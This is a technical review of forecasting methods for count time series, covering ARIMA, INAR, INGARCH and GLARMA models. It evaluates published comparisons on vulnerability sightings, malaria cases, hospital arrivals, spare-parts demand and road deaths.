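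Homburg and colleagues estimated the parameters from simulated series of 75, 250 and 2,500 observations. The count model's median forecast was exactly right at least 60% of the time, while the normal model's rate fell as low as 30%. Longer series helped the count model much more than the normal model. The normal model overstated the 95% quantile in about 40% of series at every length, because more data can't correct a distribution with the wrong shape.

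An exponentially weighted average gives recent counts more weight. With 250 observations and an autocorrelation of 0.55, even a rounded version of this average had better median forecasts than the normal AR(1) for means up to 3. Some of that advantage may again come from the rounding.

The last set of simulations added a trend and a 12-period season. A seasonal ARIMA model with differencing usually did considerably worse than a normal regression with a fixed seasonal pattern and AR(1) errors. The simulated season was fixed, while seasonal differencing assumes that it shifts at random. The regression still did worse than the count model. With a baseline mean of about 7 and the strongest trend and season, it gave the exact median in 19% of series, compared with 59% for the count model. For the 95% quantile, the figures were 11% and 49%.

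Exact matches are a strict standard, though, because a median of 8 instead of 7 counts as a miss but adds little to the absolute error. In that same case, the absolute error of the regression's median forecasts was only 8% higher than the true model's.

Homburg and colleagues conclude that forecasters should avoid the normal approximation for high quantiles whenever the mean is 10 or less, and for the median too unless autocorrelation is low. In their study, however, the count model always came from the same family as the process that generated the data, a match no forecaster can guarantee in practice. A badly chosen count model could lose some or all of its advantage over the normal approximation.

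### Where ARIMA is adequate

ARIMA models are most clearly suitable when counts are large. For Poisson counts, the lower end of a normal 95% interval stays above zero once the mean exceeds 3.84. This is a minimum requirement for a sensible forecast. *Time series of counts* gives a much more cautious threshold of 100.

Overdispersion raises the requirement quickly. With a negative binomial variance of μ + αμ², the lower end is above zero only if

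μ(1 − 3.84α) > 3.84

An α of 0.1 requires a mean above 6.2, and an α of 0.2 requires one above 16.6. If α is 0.26 or more, no mean is large enough, because the standard deviation grows in proportion to the mean. The moment estimate of α in the example is 2.7. Adding days into weeks or months gives larger counts but loses detail, and strongly clustered counts won't become normally distributed just because they are larger.

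A long history makes an ARIMA model's parameters easier to estimate. Estimating a weak autocorrelation to within 0.1 either way takes about 380 observations, more than a year of daily data. Estimating a weekly pattern also takes many weeks, because 28 days contain only four of each weekday. A model that used only seasonal differencing would forecast three reports on day 32 because day 25 had three.

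Strong autocorrelation is a good reason to use ARIMA instead of a model that ignores past counts. With an autocorrelation of 0.8, using the latest count cuts the expected squared error by 64%. But in the simulations, the normal model's disadvantage against a suitable count model also grew with autocorrelation, so the case for ARIMA is strongest when counts are both large and strongly autocorrelated. Seasonality alone is a weaker reason to use ARIMA, because a Poisson regression can include the month or weekday as a covariate.

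ARIMA can also be adequate for small counts when only the mean matters. The count process that Homburg and colleagues started from has an expected next count of αy_T + (1 − α)μ. An AR(1) has the same formula with φ in place of α, so the two models should have nearly equal squared errors once there are enough data to estimate the parameters. Homburg and colleagues cite simulations by Maiti, Biswas and Das in which normal models predicted the mean as well as count models did but predicted quantiles poorly.

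Bisaglia and Gerolimetto reported a very different result from simulations of the same count process. With an average count of 10 and an autocorrelation of 0.9, the AR(1) had a squared error of about 12.3 one step ahead, against 1.9 for the count model. The AR(1) figure is hard to accept because the variance of the series was 10, so forecasting the average every time would have done better. The fitted values of φ averaged 0.84 or more, which should have given a squared error of about 2. The AR(1) forecasts were most likely calculated incorrectly, so the result is poor evidence against using ARIMA for the mean.

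## Count models that remember the recent past

Three common kinds of model, INAR, INGARCH and GLARMA, combine a count distribution with memory. They differ in how yesterday's count enters today's forecast.

### INAR: survivors and new arrivals

An AR(1) model multiplies yesterday's value by a fraction, which rarely gives a whole number. An INAR(1) (integer-valued autoregressive) model uses coin tosses instead, a method called binomial thinning. Each of yesterday's events survives into today with probability p, independently of the others, and a random number of new events arrives:

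y_t = p ∘ y_{t−1} + ε_t

The ring means tossing a coin for each event and counting the survivors. The arrivals ε_t usually follow a Poisson distribution with mean λ. Homburg and colleagues used this process as the starting point for their simulations. *spINAR* (Faymonville, Riffo and colleagues, 2024) traces the model to papers by McKenzie in 1985 and by Al-Osh and Alzaid in 1987.

*Integer-valued autoregressive process with flexible marginal and innovation distributions* (2020) describes the usual interpretation of the model, a population made up of survivors and immigrants. This suits the number of patients on a ward, because a patient there today may still be there tomorrow. The model works the same way for reports about a software flaw if each report has probability p of prompting one follow-up the next day, which counts as the survivor.

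If p is below 1, the series is stationary, with a long-run mean of λ/(1 − p). A version that uses counts from several past days is stationary if its survival probabilities add up to less than 1.

Here is one step for the 28-day example, with p set to 0.5 for illustration. To keep the long-run mean at 0.286, λ has to be 0.143. Day 25 had three reports, so the chances of 0, 1, 2 and 3 survivors on day 26 are 1/8, 3/8, 3/8 and 1/8. The forecast adds up every combination of survivors and arrivals that gives a total of k, as in *Approximate Bayesian Forecasting* (2017):

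P(k) = Σ P(s survivors) × P(k − s arrivals)

A single report on day 26 could be one survivor and no arrivals (0.375 × 0.867) or no survivors and one arrival (0.125 × 0.124), for a total probability of 0.34. The probabilities of 0, 2 and 3 reports are 0.11, 0.37 and 0.16, leaving 0.02 for four or more.

After a day with three reports, the INAR model's expected count is 1.64, the same as for the AR(1) with φ = 0.5. The INAR forecast has a variance of 0.89 after three reports and only 0.14 after a day with none, while the AR(1) forecast has the same variance every day.

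A report survives h days with probability p^h, so the forecast h days ahead is a binomial number of survivors plus Poisson arrivals with mean 0.286 × (1 − p^h). After a week, each of the three reports has less than a 1% chance of surviving, so the forecast is almost the same as the constant-rate Poisson forecast.

Jia, Kechagias and colleagues (2020), in *Count Time Series Modeling with Gaussian Copulas*, point out that the correlation between counts h days apart is p^h, which can't be negative. In the example, every day with reports was followed by a quiet day, so none of the eight reports survived. The best estimate of p is therefore zero, which reduces the model to a constant-rate Poisson. Some memory is still possible, because even with p = 0.31 there would be a 5% chance of none of the eight surviving.

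Ruling out negative correlation matters little when events are rare. Two Poisson counts, each with a mean of 0.286, can't have a correlation below −0.29, since neither count can fall below zero to offset a high value in the other. The restriction can matter when events are more frequent. For example, Jia and colleagues analyze weekly soft drink sales with a negative lag-one autocorrelation, using a model that converts a hidden normal series into counts.

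Analysts rarely check the coin-toss assumption, known as binomial thinning. Goto and Fujimori (2023) developed a test for it in *A test for counting sequences of integer-valued autoregressive models* and applied it to monthly cases of anorexia in animals in New Zealand. They concluded that binomial thinning was not appropriate for that series. Binomial thinning would also be wrong for a flaw if one report often prompted several more, because a coin toss allows each report to lead to at most one.

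### INGARCH: a mean that follows recent counts

In an INGARCH model, also called a Poisson autoregression, the count has a Poisson distribution whose mean changes every day. (The name stands for integer-valued generalized autoregressive conditional heteroscedastic.) The INGARCH(1,1) version is

μ_t = ω + a·y_{t−1} + b·μ_{t−1}

The coefficient a controls the response to yesterday's count, and b carries over part of yesterday's mean. Substituting the formula into itself repeatedly gives the version in Davis and Liu (2012), *Theory and Inference for a Class of Observation-Driven Models*:

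μ_t = ω/(1 − b) + a(y_{t−1} + b·y_{t−2} + b²·y_{t−3} + …)

Three parameters are therefore enough for every past count to affect the forecast, with older counts mattering less.

To keep the mean positive, ω must be positive and a and b can't be negative. The series is stationary if a + b is below 1, and its long-run mean is then ω/(1 − a − b).

Suppose a = 0.3 and b = 0.5 in the example. A long-run mean of 0.286 requires ω = 0.057. If the mean for day 25 was 0.286 and three reports arrived, the mean for day 26 is

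0.057 + 0.3 × 3 + 0.5 × 0.286 = 1.10

The Poisson formula then gives a 33% chance of no reports and a 10% chance of three or more. Day 26 had no reports, so the mean for day 27 is 0.057 + 0.5 × 1.10 = 0.61. After two more days without reports, the mean falls to 0.36 and then 0.24, slightly below the long-run average.

The changing mean also produces overdispersion. Over the long run, the variance is

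μ × [1 − (a + b)² + a²] / [1 − (a + b)²]

With these coefficients, the model's variance is 25% above the mean. The variance in the example is 78% above the mean, so memory of this strength would explain only part of the excess. A negative binomial version adds variance within each day.

Because a and b can't be negative, this model can't represent a busy day that makes the next one quieter, or a covariate that lowers the rate. Liboschik and colleagues describe a log-linear version that allows both. It models log μ_t and uses log(y_{t−1} + 1) in place of yesterday's count.

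### GLARMA: past errors in the log mean

GLARMA (generalized linear autoregressive moving average) models start from Poisson or negative binomial regression and add a memory term Z_t to the log mean. Covariates and offsets enter as usual. In a simple version with one autoregressive term,

log μ_t = β0 + β1x1 + … + Z_t

Z_t = φ(Z_{t−1} + e_{t−1})

e_t = (y_t − μ_t) / (standard deviation of y_t given μ_t)

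The standardized error e_t measures how surprising a count was. Dunsmuir and Scott (2015) warn in *The glarma Package for Observation-Driven Time Series Regression of Counts* that without some scaling of the errors, the means of a Poisson model can grow without limit or collapse to zero. In *Time-Varying Poisson Autoregression*, Angelini, Cavaliere and colleagues (2022) divide by the mean instead of the standard deviation, which makes the errors larger for rare events. If three reports arrive on a day with a mean of 0.286, the error is 5.1 when divided by the standard deviation and 9.5 when divided by the mean.

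With φ = 0.3 and Z_25 = 0, the error of 5.1 gives Z_26 = 1.52. The mean for day 26 is therefore 0.286 × e^1.52 = 1.31. This is similar to the INGARCH forecast, but the models respond very differently to larger bursts:

| Reports on day 25 | Mean for day 26: INAR (p = 0.5) | INGARCH (a = 0.3, b = 0.5) | GLARMA (φ = 0.3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.14 | 0.20 | 0.24 |
| 1 | 0.64 | 0.50 | 0.43 |
| 3 | 1.64 | 1.10 | 1.31 |
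| 6 | 3.14 | 2.00 | 7.06 |

Each extra report adds a fixed amount to the INAR and INGARCH means but multiplies the GLARMA mean. If φ were 0.5, six reports would raise the next day's GLARMA mean to 60.

No equally simple condition guarantees that a GLARMA model is stationary. In the version above, φ must lie between −1 and 1, but Davis and Liu note that researchers have established stability only for very simple specifications. Those specifications exclude covariates, so a forecaster who uses covariates has to simulate the fitted model to check that it behaves sensibly.

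### Forecasting several days ahead

One-day forecasts from INGARCH and GLARMA need only the formulas above. A two-day forecast is harder because the mean for the second day depends on the first day's count, which isn't known yet. An exact forecast requires averaging over every possible sequence of counts on the days before the target day. If each day could have 0 to 5 reports, a forecast for seven days ahead would involve 46,656 sequences, and one for 14 days ahead would involve 13 billion.

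Forecasters therefore simulate:

1. Calculate tomorrow's mean from the data.
2. Draw a random count from the distribution with that mean.
3. Treat the drawn count as real and use it to calculate the next day's mean.
4. Continue to the end of the forecast period, then repeat the whole process thousands of times.

The share of simulated paths with each count on a given day is the forecast distribution for that day. Adding up the days within each path gives a forecast for the weekly total that accounts for the dependence between days.

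The chance of a week with no reports is an exception, because only one sequence produces it. With the INGARCH coefficients above, the means along that sequence after day 28 are 0.24, 0.18, 0.15 and so on, and sum to 1.04. The probability is therefore e^(−1.04) = 0.35, compared with 0.14 for the constant-rate Poisson. The INGARCH model's expected total is only slightly lower, 1.8 instead of 2, so most of the difference comes from reports clustering in fewer weeks.

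These simulations usually treat the estimated coefficients as exact, as most ARIMA software does. Liboschik and colleagues say their own package does this too.

Simulated paths can also grow explosively, because a large random count produces a large error, which raises the next day's mean and makes another large count more likely. Somaraj, Chougale and colleagues (2026) say in *Count data modeling and forecasting of malaria incidence* that this risk is greatest with heavy-tailed distributions such as the negative binomial. They reduce it by forecasting with the median of the simulated means instead of the average of the simulated counts.

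The median suits large counts better than rare ones. Suppose the GLARMA model with φ = 0.3 predicts a mean of 0.286 for tomorrow. About 75% of simulated paths have no reports tomorrow, and in those paths the mean for the following day falls to 0.243. The median of the simulated means for that day is therefore 0.243, but their average is 0.302. A forecaster who used the median would underestimate the expected count by about a fifth. If a few extreme paths make the average unstable, a model that responds less strongly to bursts is a better solution than the median.

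### Malaria in Mumbai

Somaraj and colleagues studied monthly cases of *Plasmodium vivax* malaria in the Mumbai region over the 96 months from January 2012 to December 2019. Their models included a time trend, the month of the year, rainfall, maximum temperature and hours of sunshine.

The first model was a Poisson regression without memory. Almost every covariate appeared highly significant, but the model fitted very badly. Its residual deviance, a measure of misfit, was 12,401, when it should have been close to the model's 80 degrees of freedom. Misfit of that size suggests that the standard errors were about 12 times too small.

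Negative binomial regression reduced the deviance to 98. The weather covariates were no longer significant (p > 0.6), but the coefficients for August, September and October still were. Weather may still affect malaria, because the month covariates already account for the regular monsoon cycle and the weather covariates can capture only the effect of unusual weather.

The negative binomial model had a realistic variance but fit the monthly means no better than the Poisson model. Its average percentage error on the data used for fitting was 34.5%, against 33.4% for the Poisson model. Its residuals still moved in waves over time, and a Durbin–Watson test showed strong autocorrelation. After the researchers added two autoregressive terms, making it a GLARMA model, the test no longer detected autocorrelation (p = 0.65).

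The forecasting comparison used a rolling origin and four models, all with the same covariates and two autoregressive terms. These are the average percentage errors, written as fractions:

| Forecast period | Linear regression with autoregressive errors | Same, on logged counts | Poisson GLARMA | Negative binomial GLARMA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 0.49 | 0.37 | 0.33 | 0.31 |
| 6 months | 0.67 | 0.48 | 0.36 | 0.34 |
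| 9 months | 0.74 | 0.51 | 0.37 | 0.35 |
| 12 months | 0.77 | 0.53 | 0.38 | 0.36 |

The negative binomial GLARMA was best at every length, and its accuracy varied least between starting dates. At 12 months, the standard deviation of its error was 0.06, compared with 0.50 for the linear model.

All four models had memory, so the table doesn't show how much memory helped. Measuring that would require including a negative binomial regression without autoregressive terms in the same test. The results are better evidence for the count models' treatment of the mean and variance, but the comparison isn't quite fair. The researchers adjusted the logged model's forecasts upward to predict the mean, while the GLARMA forecasts were medians. Percentage error favours lower forecasts, because a forecast that is too low can't be wrong by more than 100%. This may explain some of the gap between the logged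 model and the GLARMA models.

The monthly counts were large, with typical errors of several hundred cases, so the study is weak evidence about series that are mostly zeros. The forecasts also used the actual weather from the months being predicted, which a real forecaster wouldn't have. All four models had this advantage, so it probably affects their absolute accuracy more than their ranking.

### Emergency arrivals in Santiago de Compostela

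*Forecasting emergency department arrivals using INGARCH models* (Reboredo, Barba-Queiruga and colleagues, 2023) applied INGARCH(1,1) models to daily arrivals at a large Spanish hospital from 2015 to 2020. Arrivals averaged about 400 a day, with a variance of 4,837. The models included covariates for Mondays, weekends, winter and the period after the COVID-19 outbreak.

The researchers compared a Poisson version with two negative binomial versions. In the best one, a was 0.26 and b was 0.67. Their sum of 0.93 means that the effect of an unusually busy day on the expected count takes about ten days to halve.

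For one-day forecasts in 2019 and 2020, the best negative binomial version and the Poisson version forecast the mean almost equally well, with mean squared errors of 979 and 981 respectively. But the negative binomial version had better forecast distributions. Its PIT histogram was nearly flat, while the Poisson version's was U-shaped, a sign that the Poisson forecasts were too narrow.

Reboredo and colleagues conclude that INGARCH works better than the Poisson model, especially for unusually quiet or busy days. But their Poisson model was itself an INGARCH model, with a = 0.18 and b = 0.77. The study therefore shows the value of allowing for overdispersion, but it can't show whether memory helps, because every model had it. It also included no ARIMA model.

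### Checking for leftover dependence

Before adding memory, an analyst can check whether a simpler model has left any dependence unexplained, usually by calculating the autocorrelations of the standardized errors e_t at several lags. If no dependence remains, each autocorrelation has a standard error of about 1/√n, according to Dunsmuir and Scott. For 28 days, two standard errors either side of zero again gives a range of −0.38 to 0.38. A Ljung–Box test checks several lags at once.

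Sparse data make this check weak. If the two reports on day 9 of the example had arrived on day 24 instead, next to the three on day 25, the lag-one autocorrelation would have been 0.26 instead of −0.17. Neither value is strong evidence of dependence. Dunsmuir and Scott also warn that residuals from count regressions are often a poor guide to which memory terms to include, especially when dependence is weak or moderate.

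A large autocorrelation doesn't always mean the model needs a memory term. A missing weekday covariate leaves a pattern in the errors that repeats every seven days, and an unrecorded change in the rate keeps them positive or negative for long periods. It is better to add a known cause as a covariate first, because its future values may be easy to predict.

A model's forecast errors can be uncorrelated even when its forecast distribution is wrong. At the Spanish hospital, the Poisson version's errors had an autocorrelation of only 0.03 in 2019 and 2020, but its forecasts were too narrow. Detecting this problem requires a PIT histogram or a proper score.

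### When memory is worth its parameters

For an AR(1) process with autocorrelation ρ, knowing the latest value reduces the variance of the one-day forecast error by a share of ρ². Estimating the coefficient from n observations adds back a share of roughly 1/n. Memory therefore improves the expected squared error only when ρ is larger than about 1/√n:

| Days of data | Autocorrelation needed to break even |
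|---|---|
| 28 | 0.19 |
| 100 | 0.10 |
| 365 | 0.05 |

This is only a rough guide for count models, since it assumes a single memory coefficient and a well-estimated mean. Rare events may need more data because a few bursts can dominate the estimate.

The benefit also depends on how far ahead the forecast is. If the autocorrelation is 0.5 at one day and halves with each further day, the latest count reduces the error variance by 25% one day ahead, 6% two days ahead and almost nothing a week ahead. The benefit lasts longer in more persistent series, such as the Spanish hospital's, where a busy day would still affect the forecast two weeks later.

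Memory can increase the variance of a weekly total even when it hardly changes the expected count. In the INAR example with p = 0.5, the weekly total has a mean of 2 and a variance of 4.9, compared with a variance of 2 under a Poisson model. A model without memory would underestimate the probability of both quiet and very busy weeks.

An analyst can choose the number of memory terms with the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), which favors an extra parameter only if it raises the log-likelihood by more than half the natural logarithm of the number of observations. That threshold is 1.7 for 28 daily counts and 3.0 for a year of them. Filosi, Ceccarelli and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable model selection for count time series with structural breaks*, used the BIC to choose among 108,040 models of weekly organ transplants in the United States and Italy, with up to eight past counts and eight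 past means in each model. They then tested forecasts 4, 8 and 12 weeks ahead. Covariates for COVID-19 and mortality added little to the forecasts beyond past counts and calendar effects.

Such a wide search needs a long record, and Filosi and colleagues had more than ten years of data. Dunsmuir and Scott recommend starting with one or two terms. They also advise against starting with equal numbers of autoregressive and moving-average terms. When there is little real dependence, these terms can cancel each other out, and the software may then fail to find a solution.

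## What comparisons on real data found

Tests on real series usually compare methods that differ in several ways at once, and many use models closely related to Poisson regression and ARIMA instead of the plain versions.

### Sightings of single software flaws

The 2025 study by Bonhomme and Dulaunoy compares the two kinds of model directly. They began with a seasonal SARIMAX model of a flaw's daily sightings. Some of its forecasts were negative, others stayed near zero far into the future, and the intervals were extremely wide. They then removed the seasonal terms, log-transformed the counts as log(y + 1) and added a severity score. These changes helped a little, but with only 10 to 15 days of data, a spike in sightings could still make the model predict a fall below zero, and its intervals often spanned many orders of magnitude.

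Combining logarithms with differencing easily produces such intervals. In the 28-day example, a random walk fitted to log(y + 1) gives an upper 95% limit of 2.1 reports one day ahead, 19 a week ahead and 416 four weeks ahead, although no day in the record had more than three. The uncertainty adds up on the logarithmic scale, so it multiplies when converted back to counts. Bonhomme and Dulaunoy don't give the number of terms or rounds of differencing in their models, so it's unclear how much of the problem a simpler ARIMA model would have avoided.

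Bonhomme and Dulaunoy next applied Poisson regression to flaws with many sightings. Its forecasts couldn't be negative and looked steadier. But the evidence is plots for three flaws, which they judged by eye. Choosing flaws with many sightings also made forecasting easier than it would be for a typical flaw.

For one of the three flaws, the researchers removed all data after 1 November 2025 and compared the Poisson forecast with what happened next. The forecast was too high. The regression used time as a covariate, so it extended the earlier rise exponentially. This check probably covered only a few days, because the study is dated 5 November.

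Bonhomme and Dulaunoy also tried two simple curves. For flaws past their peak, they used exponential decay:

y(t) = a e^(−bt) + c

Sightings fall toward a floor of c. If b is 0.1, the excess over the floor halves about every week. For flaws still attracting attention, they used a logistic curve:

y(t) = L / (1 + e^(−k(t − t0)))

The logistic curve rises toward a maximum of L and grows fastest on day t0. An automatic rule picks this curve if recent sightings trend upward and the decay curve otherwise. Because the fitting procedure doesn't allow a negative k, the logistic curve can level off but never fall, so it can't describe a burst that fades. On a flaw with years of regular sightings, the decay curve fit poorly, and recent bursts hardly affected the logistic curve. As fitted, both curves give one number per day and no probabilities.

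### Scores for the count models

Bonhomme and Dulaunoy (2026) replaced these visual checks with scores in *Borrowing Strength Across Vulnerabilities*. They left out SARIMAX, so their test doesn't measure how much worse SARIMAX is than the count models.

The first experiment used five flaws. Each model forecast the next seven days from all the data so far, and the starting date then moved forward by one day, giving 2,296 forecasts per model. The simplest methods estimate only a rate, so Bonhomme and Dulaunoy used that rate as the mean of a Poisson distribution.

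| Model | CRPS | RMSSE | PIT error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean of the last 7 days | 0.274 | 0.298 | 0.146 |
| Negative binomial hurdle | 0.308 | 0.362 | 0.071 |
| Poisson hurdle | 0.321 | 0.372 | 0.105 |
| Last day's count | 0.321 | 0.342 | 0.172 |
| Negative binomial, constant rate | 0.377 | 0.541 | 0.230 |
| Poisson, time trend | 0.426 | 0.456 | 0.180 |
| Croston's method, corrected for bias | 0.564 | 0.461 | 0.258 |
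| Poisson, constant rate | 0.579 | 0.618 | 0.282 |
| Negative binomial, time trend | 4.532 | 7.641 | 0.286 |

The RMSSE is the squared-error counterpart of the MASE, applied here to the median forecast. The PIT error is the average distance between the PIT histogram and a flat one. Lower values are better for all three measures.

The 7-day mean's forecast was a Poisson distribution, so its lead is not evidence against count distributions. The constant-rate model also forecast a Poisson distribution, but its CRPS was more than double. The two forecasts differed only in their means, which came from the last week for the 7-day mean and from the whole record for the constant-rate model. When an early burst fades, the average over the whole record stays too high for a long time.

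The order reverses in the 28-day example, where nothing fades: using all earlier days gives better one-day Poisson forecasts than using only the previous seven. Over days 15 to 28, the average CRPS is 0.280 with all earlier days and 0.317 with the previous seven (lower is better).

The 7-day mean also has the serious weakness that it is zero after a week without sightings, so the forecast rules out any sighting. CRPS penalizes this error only mildly. The negative binomial hurdle had half the PIT error, so it is better for someone who needs to know the chance of a bad day.

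Without covariates, the two constant-rate models both estimate the mean as the plain average, so their expected counts were the same on every date. The difference between their scores, 0.377 and 0.579, therefore comes from the shape of the distribution. Suppose an old burst has left the average at 3 a day, but there are no sightings today. The Poisson forecast gave that outcome a 5% chance and gets a CRPS of 2.0. A negative binomial with α = 4 gave it a 53% chance and gets 0.64. The wider distribution describes bursts better and is also penalized less when the mean is out of date.

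Bonhomme and Dulaunoy conclude that a time trend is harmful, but their results are mixed. Adding a trend improved the Poisson model's CRPS from 0.579 to 0.426. Only the negative binomial version failed, and they attribute this to its heavier tail. The tail can't be the whole explanation, because even the median forecasts were far off, with an RMSSE of 7.6. Negative binomial regression gives less weight to days with high expected counts, so it may have fitted a steeper slope. A few extremely high forecasts could account for most of the average error.

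The number 2,296 makes the test look larger than it is, because forecasts that start a day apart share six of their seven days, and all of the forecasts come from five flaws. The averages also give more weight to flaws with longer records, and one record runs to nearly four years. Bonhomme and Dulaunoy give no margin of error for the differences, so the gap between 0.274 and 0.308 might not hold for other flaws. They also don't say whether the hurdle models included a trend, so it's hard to tell how much the hurdle itself helped.

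### Normal errors on spare parts

*fable.intermittent* (Damato, Zambon and colleagues, 2026) compared eleven methods on four collections of sales and spare-parts series. Two of the methods were ARMA models (ARIMA without differencing) with normal errors, both adapted for series with many zeros. One uses a Markov chain to model separately whether any demand occurs, so the chance of demand depends on whether the previous period had any. The other keeps the mean positive. The comparison didn't include plain ARIMA.

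The sparsest collection covers monthly demand for 5,000 Royal Air Force spare parts over seven years, with zeros in 90% of months. Damato and colleagues used each method to make two 12-month forecasts for every part. They scored the mean with the RMSSE and the rest of the distribution with quantile scores. At the 99.5% quantile, the score penalizes a forecast that is too low 199 times as heavily as one that is too high by the same amount.

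| Method | Mean | 50% quantile | 75% quantile | 97.5% quantile | 99.5% quantile |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Past frequencies | 0.703 | 0.316 | 0.474 | 0.400 | 0.234 |
| Negative binomial with a smoothed mean | 0.704 | 0.316 | 0.474 | 0.407 | 0.215 |
| Poisson with a changing rate | 0.720 | 0.383 | 0.543 | 0.472 | 0.375 |
| ARMA with a Markov chain | 0.703 | 0.536 | 0.798 | 0.429 | 0.309 |
| ARMA with a positive mean | 0.715 | 0.549 | 0.805 | 0.429 | 0.309 |

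The method in the first row uses the share of past months with each level of demand as the probability of that level in every future month. It ignores the order of the months, yet only one of the eleven methods had a lower error for the mean, by 0.001. The ARMA model with a Markov chain forecast the mean equally well, but its score for the median was 70% worse.

The 28-day example shows how this happens. Here are the quantiles of a normal distribution with the observed mean and variance, next to those of the negative binomial with α = 2.7:

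| Quantile | Normal | Negative binomial |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.29 | 0 |
| 75% | 0.77 | 0 |
| 97.5% | 1.7 | 2 |
| 99.5% | 2.1 | 4 |

The normal quantiles are too high in the middle, roughly right at 97.5% and too low at the extreme. The spare-parts scores follow the same pattern, with the smallest gap at 97.5%. The very poor median scores matter little when the median is nearly always zero. The 99.5% quantile determines how many parts to keep in stock, and the two ARMA models scored 32% worse than past frequencies at that quantile.

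Using a count distribution did not always improve the results. The Poisson method scored worse than both ARMA models at the 97.5% and 99.5% levels. Damato and colleagues explain that the method's rate often varied too little, so it behaved much like an ordinary Poisson model and underestimated large orders.

Damato, Rubattu and colleagues found the same weakness in the tail on a larger dataset of 30,490 series of daily item sales at Walmart stores (*Intermittent time series forecasting*, 2026). The ARMA model with a Markov chain had a 99% quantile score 2.4 times that of forecasts based on past frequencies, where lower is better.

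### Road deaths and casualties

Quddus (2007), in *Time Series Count Data Models*, tested ARIMA against count models on two British series. The first, annual road deaths, averaged 5,769. Quddus fitted the models to data from 1950–2000 and forecast the next five years. ARIMA had an error of 2.8%, the INAR model 6.0%, and two negative binomial regressions that did not account for dependence between years about 23%.

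The regressions failed because their formula for the mean included traffic volume, with an estimated effect that more traffic brings more deaths, but since the mid-1960s deaths had fallen while traffic grew. ARIMA and INAR could use the latest death toll, which already reflected safer roads. Five forecasts are too few to show whether ARIMA or INAR is more accurate.

The second series was monthly car casualties in central London, which averaged 61. Quddus used 14 years for fitting and ten months for testing, with the introduction of the congestion charge and the total number of accidents in London as covariates. This time SARIMA was the least accurate, with a mean absolute error of 9.8 casualties on the data used for fitting, compared with 8.3 for negative binomial regression and 6.1 for INAR.

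The models ranked in the same order on the ten test months, but the published errors are implausibly small. They range from 0.91% for INAR to 1.36% for SARIMA, while even a forecast equal to the true mean would miss a Poisson count averaging 61 by about 10% in a typical month. The published figures may be in a unit other than percent.

Quddus concludes that treating counts as whole numbers matters more when they are low. That is true in general, but a mean of 61 isn't very low, and the absolute error depends only on the point forecast. The SARIMA model differenced the series twice, from month to month and from year to year. Seasonal differencing also did badly in simulations by Homburg and colleagues, so it may explain more of the gap than the assumption of normal errors does.

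In *Analyzing count data using a time series model*, Deb (2021) studied rarer events, the deaths of van drivers in Great Britain, which ranged from 2 to 17 a month. On the 12 test months, a Poisson regression without memory had a much worse Brier score than three count models with memory. The Brier score is a proper score for the probabilities of exact counts.

That gap is suspiciously large, because the autoregressive term in the GLARMA model was only 0.065, with a standard error of 0.079, and the regression had fitted the earlier years almost equally well. The published ranked probability scores, between 0.0001 and 0.0003, can't be right either, because a perfect Poisson forecast of a count averaging 9 would have an expected score of about 1.7. The study is weak evidence that an autoregressive term helps, and it didn't include an ARIMA model.

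### Why the rankings differ

Much of the apparent conflict comes from differences in the size of the counts. Bonhomme and Dulaunoy found that their SARIMAX forecasts failed for individual vulnerabilities, but they note that such models can perform well for the total number. They cite a 2022 paper by Leverett, Rhode and Wedgbury from Vuln4Cast, a project that forecasts how many vulnerabilities will be published worldwide.

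Forecasting total reports across many flaws avoids most of the difficulties of forecasting reports for a single flaw. Suppose 1,000 independent flaws each attract reports like the one in the example, with a daily mean of 0.286 and a variance of 0.508. Their total has a mean of 286 and a standard deviation of 22.5, so a normal 95% interval runs from about 242 to 330, and negative values and long runs of zeros are no longer a concern. Real flaws aren't fully independent, since one attack campaign can involve many of them, but the total is still far smoother than any single series. The total also has years of history, compared with only days for a new flaw.

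The length of the history changes the ranking of methods even among similar products. In the benchmark by Damato and colleagues, the car-parts series were only 24 months long, which left 12 or 18 months for fitting. On these series, the ARMA model with a positive mean had an RMSSE of 1.611, nearly twice the 0.838 for past frequencies. On 280 series with more than five years of daily Walmart sales, the same model had a lower error than past frequencies, 0.844 against 0.899. Recent Walmart sales helped predict later ones, and the series were long enough to estimate how much weight to give them.

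But that advantage applied only to the mean. At the 99.5% quantile on the same Walmart series, the ARMA model did worse than past frequencies, scoring 0.200 against 0.078. Measuring only the tail would therefore have suggested that memory is useless, even though ARMA did better on squared error. A negative binomial model with a smoothed mean largely avoided this trade-off, scoring 0.835 on the mean and 0.101 on the tail.

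### Neural networks and pretrained models

Neural networks can learn from thousands of series at once instead of fitting each one separately. Damato, Rubattu and colleagues compared several networks with single-series models on more than 40,000 series of sales and spare parts. A small network called TiDE consistently beat the single-series models. Autoformer, a larger and much slower network, was less accurate.

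The networks changed how the model calculates its parameters, but the model still needed a suitable distribution. Damato and colleagues tried three with each network: the negative binomial, a hurdle version of it, and the Tweedie, which combines a spike at zero with a continuous curve for positive values. With TiDE, the choice of distribution made little difference to the median on most datasets. At the 99% quantile, the Tweedie had a better average score than the negative binomial on all five datasets.

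The gain over a good regression can be small when events are rare. Huang tested a negative binomial model whose mean and dispersion come from a neural network on weekly cases of four diseases in Japan's 47 prefectures. The forecasts covered one to four weeks ahead from 2012 to 2024. The comparison included an ordinary negative binomial regression, DeepAR (another neural network) and a persistence forecast, which takes the latest count and adds the range of past changes. These are the weighted interval scores, which approximate the CRPS:

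| Disease | Mean weekly cases per prefecture | Huang's network | Negative binomial regression | DeepAR | Persistence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Syphilis | 2.75 | 0.503 | 0.529 | 0.557 | 0.690 |
| *E. coli* infection | 1.51 | 0.594 | 0.603 | 0.624 | 0.889 |
| Legionellosis | 0.74 | 0.286 | 0.288 | 0.315 | 0.398 |
| Amebiasis | 0.34 | 0.148 | 0.149 | 0.162 | 0.213 |

Huang's network improved on the regression by 5% for syphilis but by only about 1% for the two rarest diseases. But the regression was already detailed, with covariates that included the latest count, averages over longer periods, nearby prefectures, the national level and the season. The persistence forecast, the closest of the four to a random walk, scored 43% worse than the regression on amebiasis, even with its negative values set to zero.

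Huang developed the network on the syphilis data and held out only the amebiasis data for testing, so the 5% gain may be somewhat too high. DeepAR ran with default settings, and careful tuning might have improved its results.

Pretrained forecasters learn from a large collection of unrelated series and then forecast a new one without being fitted to it. *Foundation or Formula?* (Ebrahim, Ali and El-Kotory, 2026) tested one of them, Google's TimesFM-3, released in August 2026, on simulated series. For intermittent demand, the model had no advantage over simple benchmarks built from each series' history.

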